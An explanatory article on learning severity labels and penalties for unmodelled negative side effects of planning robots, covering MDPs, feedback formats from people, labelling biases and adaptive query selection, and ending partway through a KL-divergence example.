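# Severity labels for planners that do not model their side effects

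## Planning with a model that leaves out side effects

A severity label records a person's judgment of whether a machine's action causes no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a course of action before carrying it out, use these labels to correct planners that do their job well but cause damage that their model of the world leaves out. A learning program turns the labels into a penalty, and the planner plans again with the penalty included. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) introduced the first form of the method. Most of the direct evidence on it since then comes from Sandhya Saisubramanian, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and later at Oregon State University, and her co-authors.

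### A robot, a box and a rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible, and a rug lies in between.

The robot plans with a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. An MDP has a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment. In the researchers' simulated version of the box problem, the floor is a grid of 15 by 15 cells, and a state consists of the robot's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface in its cell. The MDP also has a set of actions, which here are the robot's moves. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, if the wheels slip one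 time in five, a push to the right succeeds with probability 0.8. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

The reward R(s, a) is the number received for taking action a in state s. Every action in the box problem takes one unit of time, so every action earns −1. (Planning papers often flip the sign and call this a cost of 1.) The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies a reward once for each step that it lies in the future. The box experiments used γ = 0.95.

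A policy π assigns an action to each state. Its value from a given state is the reward for the first action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all states s′ that could come next. Planning means finding the policy with the highest value. Suppose the wheels never slip, the straight route to the goal takes ten moves and crosses the rug, and the detour around the rug takes fourteen. With γ at 0.95, the straight route has a value of about −8.0 and the detour about −10.2. The planner picks the straight route, and the box leaves a streak of dirt across the rug.

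The planner calculates correctly, but it treats a push on a rug the same as a push on bare floor because nobody specified that rugs matter. The researchers call the reward that describes the assigned job the task objective, and the policy that is best for that job alone the primary policy.

### Why designers leave things out, and why they trust the rest

A designer who had thought of the rug could have put it into the reward. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey of the field, explains why designers often fail to do this. An action has more consequences than anyone can list, which AI researchers call the ramification problem. Machines also end up in places unlike the ones where their makers tested them. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust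 and locked onto it, and the makers learned of this hazard only after they had sold the product in Asia. Users also differ from the designers and from one another in what they mind. A self-driving car designed to minimise travel time may drive through a puddle at speed and soak a pedestrian.

A model that is wrong about rugs can still be trusted on the task, because its makers built and tested it for that. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, explicitly assume that a policy that is optimal for the task in the incomplete model is also optimal for the task in the real environment. They also have a practical reason to add a penalty beside the existing reward, which leaves the tested part unchanged. Rewriting the whole reward each time a side effect turns up may make the robot worse at its job or bring in new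 risks, so the operator would have to take the system out of service and test it again.

The practical argument seems right for a vacuum cleaner or a delivery robot, but its underlying assumption can fail, as one of the survey's own cases shows. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and would not move. The cars' programming did not include the fact that birds scatter when a car creeps forward. That fact belongs in the transition function, and a penalty on harmful actions would not have put it there. The engineers added it to the system directly.

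### What counts as a side effect

A side effect (called a "negative side effect", or NSE, in the papers) is an undesired effect of the agent's actions that its model does not represent. The agent is whatever acts, here the robot. The definition excludes damage that the reward already counts, since the planner has weighed it against the task, and changes that nobody minds.

Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) describe side effects in terms of trajectories, where a trajectory is a sequence of state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ) that the agent might follow. A function N(ζ, E) gives the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows trajectory ζ in environment E. The agent does not have this function. It depends on the environment because the same moves can ruin a rug in one house and do no harm in another. How bad the result is also depends on the people living there, so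 the penalty for a trajectory has another parameter for the user's tolerance.

A side effect is immediate, or Markovian, when it shows directly after a single action, so that a trajectory of length one is enough to tell whether it occurs. Dirtying the rug is an example. Later papers include immediacy in the definition. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), for example, refers to "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects". This restriction makes labelling possible. If a floorboard cracked only after the robot had crossed it many times, no single crossing would be to blame, and a person marking state-action pairs would not know which one to mark. The method can handle harm that builds up along a route only if that harm can be divided into separate amounts for each step.

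Side effects can also be avoidable or unavoidable. A side effect is avoidable if at least one policy completes the task without causing it on any trajectory it can produce. In the researchers' driving problem, a car splashes water only when it crosses a puddle at high speed. The car can always drive slowly, at a cost of 2 per move instead of 1, so the splashing is avoidable everywhere. In the box problem, if a rug covers the whole floor between the box and its goal, dirtying the rug is unavoidable.

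The definition ignores how much avoiding a side effect interferes with the task. The dirt on the rug counts as avoidable even if the detour is ten times as long as the direct route, and Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that an owner might then prefer the dirt. Their method therefore sets a limit, called the slack, on how much worse than optimal the robot may do its task to avoid side effects.

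### Which side effects the method covers

Saisubramanian and colleagues consider only side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, are deterministic, and do not stop the agent from finishing its task.

The approach suits only side effects below a certain severity, because a planner that puts the task first will accept harm whenever avoiding it would reduce task performance by more than the slack allows. That is tolerable when the harm is damage to a rug, but not when it is injury to a person. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues state that the approach does not suit safety-critical effects. A self-driving car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals must be redesigned and tested again before it returns to the road. They conjecture that many side effects are bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to justify withdrawing the product.

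Some support for the conjecture comes from an online questionnaire whose results Saisubramanian (2021) presented in the talk *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*. It received 183 valid responses on each of two products, a vacuum robot that sprays water on the wall and a self-driving car that jolts its passengers. Respondents would tolerate mild to moderate effects but wanted as few as possible, and they were generally willing to accept slower behaviour, such as a longer route, in exchange for fewer of them. These are questionnaire answers, and people who live with the effects may feel differently.

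Determinism means that a given action in a given state always causes the side effect or never does. By contrast, the survey describes a robot that sometimes slips while pushing a box and scratches the wall in only 20% of its slips. A single mark on that action would either overstate the harm or miss it. The 2022 paper partly solves a related problem, in which one state in the model stands for several real situations with different severities. The planner can then use the average penalty, weighted by how likely each situation is.

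The condition that the task can still go ahead excludes the failures that are easiest to find, such as a robot jamming itself under a sofa, which someone will notice and investigate. A robot that dirties the rug but delivers every box on time passes its tests.

### Collect, learn, replan

The 2020 method has three steps. The robot first collects data about which actions cause side effects, from people or by trying actions out. A learning program then fits a model that predicts the penalty for every action in every state, including those it has no data on. Finally, the planner solves the original problem again, taking the predicted penalty into account.

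In the box problem, someone might mark pushes across two cells of the rug as harmful. The learning program uses two facts about each state: whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface it is on. Both marked cases have the description "pushing, on rug", so the program predicts the same penalty for pushing the box across any other rug cell. When the planner runs again, it chooses the fourteen-move route, provided the owner allows the extra time. The robot receives only a penalty signal and does not need to perceive dirt. The method works to the extent that harm correlates with something the state already records.

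Saisubramanian and colleagues treat the side-effect penalty as a second objective instead of adding it to the task reward. The model keeps its states, actions and transitions but has two reward functions, one for the task and one for side effects. They argue that time spent pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug come in different units, and that combining them in a single sum requires a weight that is hard to choose and doesn't guarantee how well the robot will still do its job. Separate objectives leave the tested task reward unchanged and let a user see what is being traded for what. The planner uses lexicographic planning, which puts the task first and reduces side effects only among policies within the slack, the allowed loss in task performance. Someone still has to decide what a clean rug is worth, but they can now do so in the units of the task, such as extra minutes.

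### Penalties that need no labels

Another family of methods does without people's judgements and penalises the agent for changing its surroundings at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β · d from the task reward at each step, where d measures how far the present state has moved from a baseline state and β sets the strength of the penalty. Their d is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states, so breaking a vase counts because no later action can restore it. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant has an incentive to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer eats it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, an agent that earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt has an incentive to put it back and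 let it break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by using the state that would have resulted had the agent skipped only its latest action. A follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), rewards the agent for keeping later tasks possible. But distance from a baseline does not measure whether anyone welcomes the change. A robot that permanently removes an old stain also puts some states out of reach, and Saisubramanian and colleagues object that such penalties may punish good side effects along with bad ones. A deviation penalty also covers only changes in the state variables, so the rug's cleanliness would have to be one of them, whereas the labelling method can work with the surface type. Labels take people's time, however, and Krakovna and colleagues doubt that methods which depend on much human input will scale to more complex and varied environments.

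### From the 2020 paper to a robot arm

The first paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at IJCAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. A year later, in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) had a person make small changes to the room, such as taking up the rug, instead of changing the robot's model. The 2022 journal paper presented the two approaches together. Changing the room can remove otherwise unavoidable side effects, which labelling cannot do, but only if the owner is able and willing to rearrange the room.

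Later work addressed the effort of collecting labels. The 2020 method used only one form of question. Anand and Saisubramanian proposed adaptive feedback selection, which chooses both the states to ask about and the form of the question, and they tested it in simulation. The journal version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), added a study in which 30 participants taught a physical Kinova arm what to avoid as it carried a plush toy and a rigid box past fragile objects. These later papers give up the strict ordering of objectives and add the learned penalty to the task reward with fixed weights, which brings back the problem of units that the 2020 method avoided. They still assume that the model includes everything the task requires, and they still work only in worlds with a countable set of states. For the arm study, the researchers used tape to divide the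 tabletop into cells.

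## Defining no, mild and severe side effects

### What a label attaches to

Saisubramanian and colleagues attach the penalty for a side effect to a state-action pair, meaning a particular action in a particular state. In the box problem, the robot leaves dirt only when it pushes a box over the rug. If a person marked the rug cell itself as harmful, the planner would also keep the robot off the rug when it has no box.

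In some problems a mark on the state would work just as well. The state in the box problem already records whether the robot is pushing, so "pushing, on rug" identifies exactly the harmful cases, whichever way the robot moves next. In the pothole problem that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein used in 2021, however, the state contains only the car's location, and the car can move in four directions at low or high speed. Driving through a pothole causes a side effect only at high speed. A mark on the location would give both speeds the same penalty, so the planner would have no reason to slow down.

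Anand and Saisubramanian write the labels for each state as a list with one entry per action, using 0 for no side effect, 1 for mild and 2 for severe. In their robot-arm problem each state has four actions, and the list (2, 0, 1, 0) means that the first action causes a severe side effect, the third a mild one and the other two none.

Marking pairs takes more labels than marking states. The pothole problem has a grid of 25 by 15 cells, which makes 375 states, and with eight actions in each there are 3,000 pairs. Whole trajectories would be far worse, since eight actions allow more than a billion different sequences of ten moves. A trajectory does give the person some context, and Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that people may find it hard to judge an action in isolation. But "that trip was bad" leaves open which step to change. (A later section deals with effects that depend on the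 robot's history.)

The label also must not depend on how the action turns out. In the 2021 version of the box problem, a push succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise slides to the right. A push along bare floor beside a rug may therefore end on the rug. The problem's 2022 rule labels a push by the surface in the robot's current cell, so this push would count as harmless and the next one, which starts on the rug, would count as harmful. Someone labeling by watching the robot could easily mark the push that slid as harmful instead.

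### Severity, probability and tolerance

"Severe" could mean that the damage is bad, that it is likely, or that the user can't stand it. The 2022 paper covers these three ideas with two functions. N(ζ, E) is the probability of a side effect, and R_N,θ(ζ, E) is the penalty for a user whose tolerance is θ, which comes from a finite set of values. Each kind of side effect, such as dirt or scratches, can have its own probability function. No function measures the damage alone, so the penalty combines how bad the damage is with how much the user minds it. A severity label is a coarse version of that penalty, with three levels instead of a continuous scale.

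The label does not include probability because the researchers assume that side effects are deterministic, so N is either 0 or 1 for every pair. In their survey of the field, Saisubramanian and colleagues also treat severity, frequency and stochasticity (whether the effect always follows) as separate properties.

If labellers don't assume that a side effect will happen, they can easily mix its probability with its severity. Suppose a robot slips on one push in ten, and one slip in five scratches the wall, so one push in fifty leaves a scratch. One person might label the push "mild" because scratches are rare, and another might label it "severe" because the scratch is deep, even though they agree about every fact. It seems better to have people rate the scratch as if it were certain to happen, and to multiply by the probability afterwards. Labellers also don't need to consider how often the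 robot will make a harmful push, because the planner adds the penalty for each one on a route.

Tolerance enters the model in more than one place. It affects the penalty through θ, and it affects the slack, which Saisubramanian and colleagues say users typically set according to their general tolerance for side effects. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein add a threshold, δ_D, for the person who can rearrange the room, who makes a change only if the total penalty exceeds it. An owner who calls the dirt "mild" because a detour would annoy them, and then also allows little slack, has counted the annoyance twice. I would be inclined to separate the two in the instructions to labellers, so that the label reflects how much the damage matters to the owner and the slack reflects how much the delay matters.

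### One model state, several real situations

A car's map might record puddles but not pedestrians, so that "fast through a puddle" is one pair in the model and two different events on the road. For such cases Saisubramanian and colleagues use the weighted average mentioned earlier, the expected penalty. If w runs over the real situations that look the same to the model, then

R_N(s, a) = Σ P(w | s) · R_N(w, a)

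where P(w | s) is the probability that the real situation is w when the model's state is s. In the 2022 experiments a mild effect has a penalty of 5 and a severe one 10. If somebody is standing near four puddles out of ten, driving fast through a puddle has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.

No label corresponds to 7, so people have to label the real situations, with or without the pedestrian in view, and the program has to average the resulting numbers. If labellers saw only what the model records, each would have to guess how many pedestrians there are.

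Averaging also makes rare harm look small. If an action is harmless 19 times in 20 and severe once, its expected penalty is 0.5, a tenth of the penalty for a mild effect that always happens. That may be acceptable if the harm is only a dirty rug. The probabilities vary with place and time, so an estimate from a quiet road would be wrong outside a school when pupils are leaving.

### The published rules

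For their test problems, the researchers wrote down which circumstances belong to each level.

| Task | No side effect | Mild | Severe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box across a floor | Moving without the box, or pushing it on any other surface | Pushing on surface type 2 | Pushing on surface type 1 | Saisubramanian and colleagues |
| Driving where there are puddles | Driving slowly, or no puddle | Driving fast through a puddle with no pedestrian near | Driving fast through a puddle with a pedestrian near | Saisubramanian and colleagues |
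| Driving where there are potholes | Driving slowly, or no pothole | Driving fast through a shallow pothole | Driving fast through a deep pothole | Saisubramanian and Zilberstein |
| Moving a block to a bin with a robot arm | Touching nothing on the way | Hitting a cardboard box | Hitting a glass bowl | Anand and Saisubramanian |

In the puddle problem, the car does the same thing in the mild and severe cases, and the severity level depends on who is nearby. The rule uses a condition the car can detect beforehand (a pedestrian is near) instead of an outcome (a pedestrian got soaked), because the planner has to choose a speed before the splash.

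Real deployment requires some decisions that the simulations leave out. In the puddle problem, "near" is a yes-or-no variable that the researchers set for each cell. On a street, somebody has to choose a distance, which probably ought to grow with speed. The pothole rule has a different weakness, which is that it brings probability back into the severity level. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call a deep pothole severe because driving fast through it *may* damage the car, in addition to making the ride unpleasant.

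In the arm problem, the severity level depends on what the arm hits. For a robot that carries different things, it should also depend on the load. The arm in the 2026 study carried both a plush toy and a rigid box, and the toy would presumably do less damage to a glass bowl than the box. The same movement through the same cell could then be mild with the toy and severe with the box, so a label that doesn't specify the load could be wrong for one of them.

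Not every test problem has two harmful levels. In the 2021 box problem, pushing the box over the rug and knocking over a vase on the way have the same penalty, although a rug can be cleaned and a broken vase stays broken. The survey treats reversibility as separate from severity. An owner may well want reversibility to affect the level, in which case the definition should include it.

### Why have two levels of harm

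Saisubramanian and colleagues chose two harmful levels for clarity, and they note that their framework allows more. One level is enough if the robot can avoid every side effect within the slack. Distinguishing mild from severe matters when some harm is unavoidable and the planner has to choose which harm to cause. Their box experiments included strict approval, in which a person disapproves every action with a side effect without indicating its severity. This worked well when the side effects were avoidable, but worse when they were not, because the robot could not tell a mild push from a severe one.

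The line between mild and severe also affects what the robot learns when people give lenient approval, meaning they disapprove only of severe side effects. The robot then learns nothing about mild effects and treats them as harmless, so raising the line slightly can remove a whole class of damage from its data. The researchers describe this threshold as tunable and specific to each problem.

"No side effect" also needs a definition. The label should cover effects that the task objective already penalizes. In the puddle problem, the objective already penalizes slow moves, so if a passenger labels slow driving mildly harmful because it wastes time, the planner counts the delay twice. The label should also mean the same thing in every state, but in practice it does not always. When people correct the robot in a state where every action does some damage, they pick the least damaging one, and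 the 2022 method records a penalty of zero for it, even though it is only less harmful than the other options.

### Who decides, and whether people agree

In the simulations, the researchers set the rule for labeling severity, and a simulated person applies it without error. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that each pair has one true label, known to the human but not the agent, and that the human's feedback is accurate. These assumptions are reasonable for testing a learning method, but in a home with two owners, the same push may have two true labels.

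The person who sets the severity levels may not be the one harmed. In the 2022 definitions, θ is the user's tolerance, but a passer-by gets wet when the user's car hits the puddle. In the 2021 pothole problem, road authorities decide which potholes to fill, while the passengers feel the bumps and the car's owner pays for the damage.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people's attitudes in 2021, asking about household robots and self-driving cars. They recruited 500 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and screened them for fluency in English and familiarity with AI. They invited 300 people over 30 to the main survey because they thought older workers were less likely to game it. After discarding incomplete responses and those that took less than a minute, they had 180 valid responses for each product.

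About 77% of respondents said they would tolerate a household robot's side effects, such as water sprayed on the wall. For the car, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs, which the researchers regarded as more severe. As a group, respondents ranked the two effects as the researchers expected, but individuals disagreed about which were tolerable. The percentages imply that at least 45% would tolerate both effects and at least 30% would tolerate the bumps but not the braking.

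Respondents also gave a tolerance score from 1 to 5. The mean was 3.06 for the household robot and 3.17 for the car, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.20 and ±0.17. The intervals are narrow because 180 people answered, but individual answers varied a great deal. The household robot's interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.35, compared with 1.41 if people had picked each of the five scores equally often.

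This is evidence about tolerance, and only indirectly about severity. Two people could agree that hard braking is worse than a bump and still disagree about whether to put up with it. The respondents also answered questions about described situations rather than labeling actions. Still, if tolerance enters the label, as it does in the formal definition, a single set of labels for all users looks hard to justify. Under the definitions, θ has a finite number of values, so a manufacturer could instead learn one penalty function for tolerant households and another for strict ones.

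To measure agreement on severity directly, a team can have two people label the same pairs under the same written rule. The share of matching labels overstates agreement when most actions are harmless, because two people who mark nearly everything "none" will match by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people label 100 pairs, each marks 80 as none, 10 as mild and 10 as severe, and they match on 85. Then p_e is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, so κ is 0.19 / 0.34, or about 0.56. Agreement is much weaker than the 85% match rate makes it seem, and the mismatches are probably concentrated among the harmful actions, which are the ones that matter.

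### A checklist for the definition

- Describe an action together with a situation, such as "pushing a box on the wool rug", and include the load if the robot carries different things.
- Rate the damage from one such action, as if it were certain to happen.
- Use conditions that both the labeller and the robot can detect before the action, and replace words like "near" and "deep" with distances.
- Give an example on each side of the line between none and mild, and of the line between mild and severe.
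- List the harms that are too serious for the scale, such as injury to a person, and tell labellers to report them instead of marking them "severe".
- Let labellers answer "not sure", so that "none" does not also stand for "I couldn't tell".
- Decide whose judgment settles a dispute, and whether people other than the owner have a say.
- Have two people label the same 50 or 100 pairs, including plenty of harmful ones, and rewrite the rule wherever they differ before collecting the rest.

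## Collecting severity labels from people

The simplest way to get a severity label is to ask a person to label an action none, mild or severe. Most formats researchers have tried ask for something easier, such as a yes or no, and use a fixed rule to turn the answer into labels. When the person did not state a severity, the rule assigns one, which is often wrong.

In one state of the robot-arm problem, the arm can move left, forward, right or back. Moving left hits a glass bowl, moving right hits a cardboard box, and the other two moves touch nothing. The true labels for left, forward, right and back are (2, 0, 1, 0), where 0 means none, 1 mild and 2 severe. The robot plans to move right. The table shows the labels this state gets under the rules of Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) and Anand, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2026). A dash means the action gets no label.

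| Format | What the person does | Labels recorded | Source of the severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | Gives a number for moving right | (–, –, 1, –) | The person |
| Strict approval | Disapproves of moving right | (–, –, 2, –) | Filled in |
| Lenient approval | Approves of moving right, since the harm is only mild | (–, –, 0, –) | Filled in |
| Annotated approval | Disapproves of moving right and marks it mild | (–, –, 1, –) | The person |
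| Plain correction | Stops the robot and moves it forward | (2, 0, 2, 2) | Filled in |
| Annotated correction | Does the same and marks the robot's move mild | (2, 0, 1, 2) | The person for "right", filled in for "left" and "back" |
| Ranking of forward against back | Picks either one | (–, 0, –, 2) or (–, 2, –, 0) | Filled in |
| Demonstration mismatch | Moves the arm forward | (–, –, 2, –) | Filled in |

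### Exact penalties and approval

In the random-query format of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the program picks a state-action pair at random and the person replies with the exact penalty, such as 5 or 10. The researchers treat this format as an ideal to compare others with, because people can't be expected to put exact numbers on randomly chosen actions. The program never asks about the same pair twice, which reduces the number of questions but doesn't show whether the person would give the same number again.

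With approval, a person says only whether an action is acceptable. Under strict approval the person's answer is accurate, since moving right does cause a side effect. The error comes from the program, which then records every disapproved action at the top of the scale. In the 2022 experiments this was the largest side-effect penalty in the problem, and in the 2026 version it is the label "severe". (A later section discusses which number a filled-in label should get.) Lenient approval labels severe effects correctly but misses mild ones.

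Annotated approval fixes both errors with one more question, which the person answers only after disapproving. If a tenth of 300 queried actions are harmful, the person gives 30 extra answers, but these may not improve the final plan much. When Anand and Saisubramanian used each format alone in simulation, plain and annotated approval performed about equally well, and both needed many questions.

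### Corrections

In a correction, the robot follows its primary policy while a person watches. If the robot is about to do something unacceptable, the person stops it and chooses another action. The program labels the chosen action "none" and treats every other action in that state as unacceptable. If the person does not step in, the program labels the robot's action "none" and gets no information about the alternatives.

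In a state with four actions, one plain correction therefore produces one "none" and three "severe" labels, however harmful the actions really are. In the example above, two of the three "severe" labels are wrong, because moving right is only mildly harmful and moving back is harmless. The problem grows with the number of actions. The simulated car has eight actions, and its four slow moves are harmless near a puddle. If the person corrects a fast move to a slow move in the same direction, the program wrongly labels the other three slow moves "severe".

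Corrections can still work well, because a planner needs only one good action in each state and the person has supplied one. Saisubramanian and colleagues found that corrections needed few samples and gave this as the reason. The false labels do more damage when the supplied action does not suit the task. If the person backs the arm away from the box, for example, the program will treat moving away from the goal as the only safe move. Where every action does some damage, the "none" label is wrong too.

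Annotated corrections, as Anand and colleagues define them, add the severity of only the action that the robot attempted. The untried actions still count as unacceptable, and because their severity is unknown, Anand and colleagues' general rule labels them "severe". The person could instead mark all four actions in the state, which would take longer but leave no severities to assume.

### Ranking

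For a ranking query, the program selects two actions in the same state, and a person chooses the safer one. The program labels the chosen action "none" and the other "severe". If the two are equally safe or equally unsafe, the choice is random.

This rule gives two correct labels only if one action is harmless and the other is severely harmful. There are five other combinations:

- Two harmless actions: one of them becomes "severe".
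- A harmless action and a mild one: the mild one becomes "severe".
- Two mild actions: one becomes "none" and the other "severe", so both labels are wrong.
- A mild action and a severe one: the mild one becomes "none".
- Two severe actions: one of them becomes "none".

The last case is the most worrying, because the robot can learn that breaking a glass bowl is fine even when the person has answered the question correctly. Adding the answers "both fine" and "both harmful" would remove the errors on ties between harmless actions and between severe ones. But when a mild action is compared with a severe one, the rule would still label the mild one harmless, because it treats a ranking as two absolute judgments.

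### Demonstrations

In the demonstration-mismatch format, a person shows the robot what to do and the program compares each demonstrated action with the robot's plan. The program labels the robot's action "none" if the two match and "severe" if they differ. The robot uses the demonstration only to find out which of its own actions might be harmful, not to copy the person.

Comparing a program's actions with a person's demonstration can produce false errors, because two people can do the same job safely in different ways. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, called these errors action mismatch noise. They studied a related problem, in which a program trained in a simulator has to find "blind spots", meaning states where its actions are unacceptable in the real world because it cannot perceive some relevant feature. For example,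 a driving program that has never seen an ambulance will not pull over for one. They point out that the noise grows with the overseer's leniency. A lenient overseer accepts many actions, so a difference from the demonstration is weak evidence of an error, whereas if only the best action is acceptable, almost any difference is a real error.

The noise can be large even if the person never makes a mistake. Anand and colleagues simulate people who choose among the safe actions with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the long-run value of the action. Suppose forward and back are equally good for the task and the robot plans to go forward. The simulated person then goes back half the time, and each time the program marks a harmless action as severe.

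Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested one remedy, in which the overseer gives the demonstration and then judges each of the agent's actions that differed from it. This removes the false alarms, but it made the agent's behaviour worse in some tests, as the next part explains.

The 2024 workshop paper, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian), also included a format based on gaze, which requires no deliberate answer. The program records where a person is looking and labels an action acceptable if its outcome lies in the direction of their average gaze, and unacceptable if it lies in the opposite direction. This seems risky for side effects, since people often look at the thing they are worried about. Someone nervously watching a glass bowl would teach the robot to move towards it. The 2026 version leaves gaze out.

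### Which states each format covers

The feedback format affects which states get labels as well as what the labels are. Saisubramanian and colleagues reported in their first paper that different feedback mechanisms introduce different biases, and that these biases influence which side effects the robot identifies.

Exact-penalty and approval queries use randomly chosen pairs, so they cover the whole state space evenly. Many of the questions are about places the robot will never visit, but the labels are representative. Corrections cover states on the robot's route, and demonstrations cover states on the person's. Both methods collect labels from neighbouring states, so 50 labels from one trip contain less information than 50 from scattered places. Saisubramanian and colleagues plotted where the questions fell in the driving problem and found that random sampling covered more of the state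 space, which they credit for its better performance.

Demonstrations are also limited because careful people avoid danger, so the program gets few examples of harmful actions and no information about the places the person avoided. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that, for this reason, adding demonstrations did not always reduce side effects. The person may also take a route that is slower than the slack allows, which the robot could not follow even if it learned correctly from the demonstration.

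Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the effect of this bias in a game called Catcher, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen catches falling fruit. In their "real" version some of the fruit was bad and had to be avoided, but the agent could not tell which. Demonstrators moved away from bad fruit early, so their data contained no states close to it. Corrections let the agent get closer before the overseer stepped in. With a lenient overseer, the resulting models had the following F1 scores on states outside the collected data (the F1 score is 1 if a model flags every blind spot and nothing else, and 0 if it finds none):

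| How the overseer gave feedback | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Judging the agent's action in random states | 0.70 |
| Corrections | 0.52 |
| Demonstrations, with every mismatch counted as an error | 0.27 |
| Demonstrations, with a review of the mismatches | 0.15 |

Reviewing the mismatches made the labels more accurate but the model worse. Most of the mismatches were false alarms in states far from the bad fruit, which the review correctly cleared. But those false alarms had also made the agent ask for help early, which kept it away from states where it had no data. In a second game, based on Flappy Bird, an agent earned −373 with reviewed demonstrations, −186 with unreviewed demonstrations and −125 with corrections. An agent that never asked for help earned −316. Cleaning up the labels is therefore not enough if they come from the wrong states.

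With a strict overseer, who accepted only the best action, corrections scored 0.46 and unreviewed demonstrations 0.48, so the difference between them nearly disappeared. Random questions scored 0.99. They did best with both overseers, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider them unrealistic because people don't normally give feedback at randomly chosen moments.

A robot that explores on its own also collects a biased sample. In the 2022 experiments, the robot explored in a simulator that returned a penalty. It chose a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time and otherwise followed its primary policy. Even so, exploration covered the smallest part of the state space. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that this is often enough, because the region around the usual route is the one that matters for the task. That argument seems weaker once the robot replans, since the penalty is meant to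 push it onto other routes.

### Adaptive feedback selection

Adaptive feedback selection (AFS) separates the choice of states from the choice of feedback format. The program chooses the states for which a person gives a demonstration or correction, so the person's route no longer determines which states get labels. AFS does not remove the false labels that a format fills in.

For each format f, the program needs to know beforehand ψ(f), the probability that the person will answer a query in that format, and C(f), the time or mental effort that answering takes. In the arm study, participants practised on four queries per format and then rated both. The only significant difference in workload was between demonstrating and approving, which averaged 2.62 and 2.11 on a seven-point scale. The probabilities are the same in every state and at every time, which Anand and colleagues describe as a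 pragmatic choice because a more detailed model would be hard to get right. But a person may be happy to demonstrate a move on an empty table and reluctant to do so next to a glass bowl.

The program keeps two sets of labels. The record, p, contains the labels from people's answers, including the filled-in ones. The prediction, q, contains the labels that a classifier trained on p gives to the same state-action pairs. One round goes as follows:

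1. Group the states into clusters by their features. (The clusters stay the same from round to round.)
2. Score each cluster by how far the previous prediction was from the record.
3. Draw a batch of states, taking more from the clusters with high scores. These are the "critical states".
4. Choose a format, and ask about those states in that format.
5. If the person answers, update the record, retrain the classifier and predict again.
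6. Stop if the budget has run out or the prediction is close enough to the record. Otherwise, start another round.

Clustering assumes that harm is correlated with certain features. In the navigation problem, where a robot crosses a city map, the features are the surface and whether there is a puddle. The robot causes no side effect on concrete, a mild one on dry grass and a severe one on grass with a puddle. No other combinations occur, so three clusters match the three severity levels exactly. Anand and Saisubramanian chose the number of clusters by counting such combinations, and more clusters generally gave better results. In a home with many features, clusters would not match severity levels so closely, and a cluster that mixes harmless and harmful states would be a poor guide to which states to ask about next.

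### Scoring a cluster with KL divergence

The score is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts another. For given frequencies p̂ and predicted frequencies q̂ over the three severity levels, it is

D(p̂ ‖ q̂) = Σ p̂(l) · ln( p̂(l) / q̂(l) )

where the sum runs over the levels l and a level with p̂(l) = 0 contributes nothing. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same and grows as the prediction gives less probability to what actually occurred. With natural logarithms, as here, its unit is the nat.

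In the 2026 example, the classifier predicted that all four actions in a state were harmless, giving (0, 0, 0, 0). The program then asked a person to approve the first action, and the person disapproved, so the record became (2, 0, 0, 0). Three of the recorded labels are "none" and one is "severe", so their frequencies are (0.75, 0, 0.25) in the order none, mild, severe, compared with predicted frequencies of (1, 0, 0).

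Anand and colleagues explain that the divergence between the predicted and observed distributions reveals a wrong prediction, but they do not calculate its value. The formula makes it infinite, because the prediction gave "severe" a probability of zero and "severe" occurred, so the last term is 0.25 · ln(0.25 / 0). The cluster weights would then be undefined, since each is a score divided by the sum of the scores.

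The usual fix is smoothing, which means giving every level at least a small probability. If the prediction becomes (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the divergence is

0.75 · ln(0.75 / 0.98) + 0.25 · ln(0.25 / 0.01) ≈ −0.20 + 0.80 = 0.60 nats

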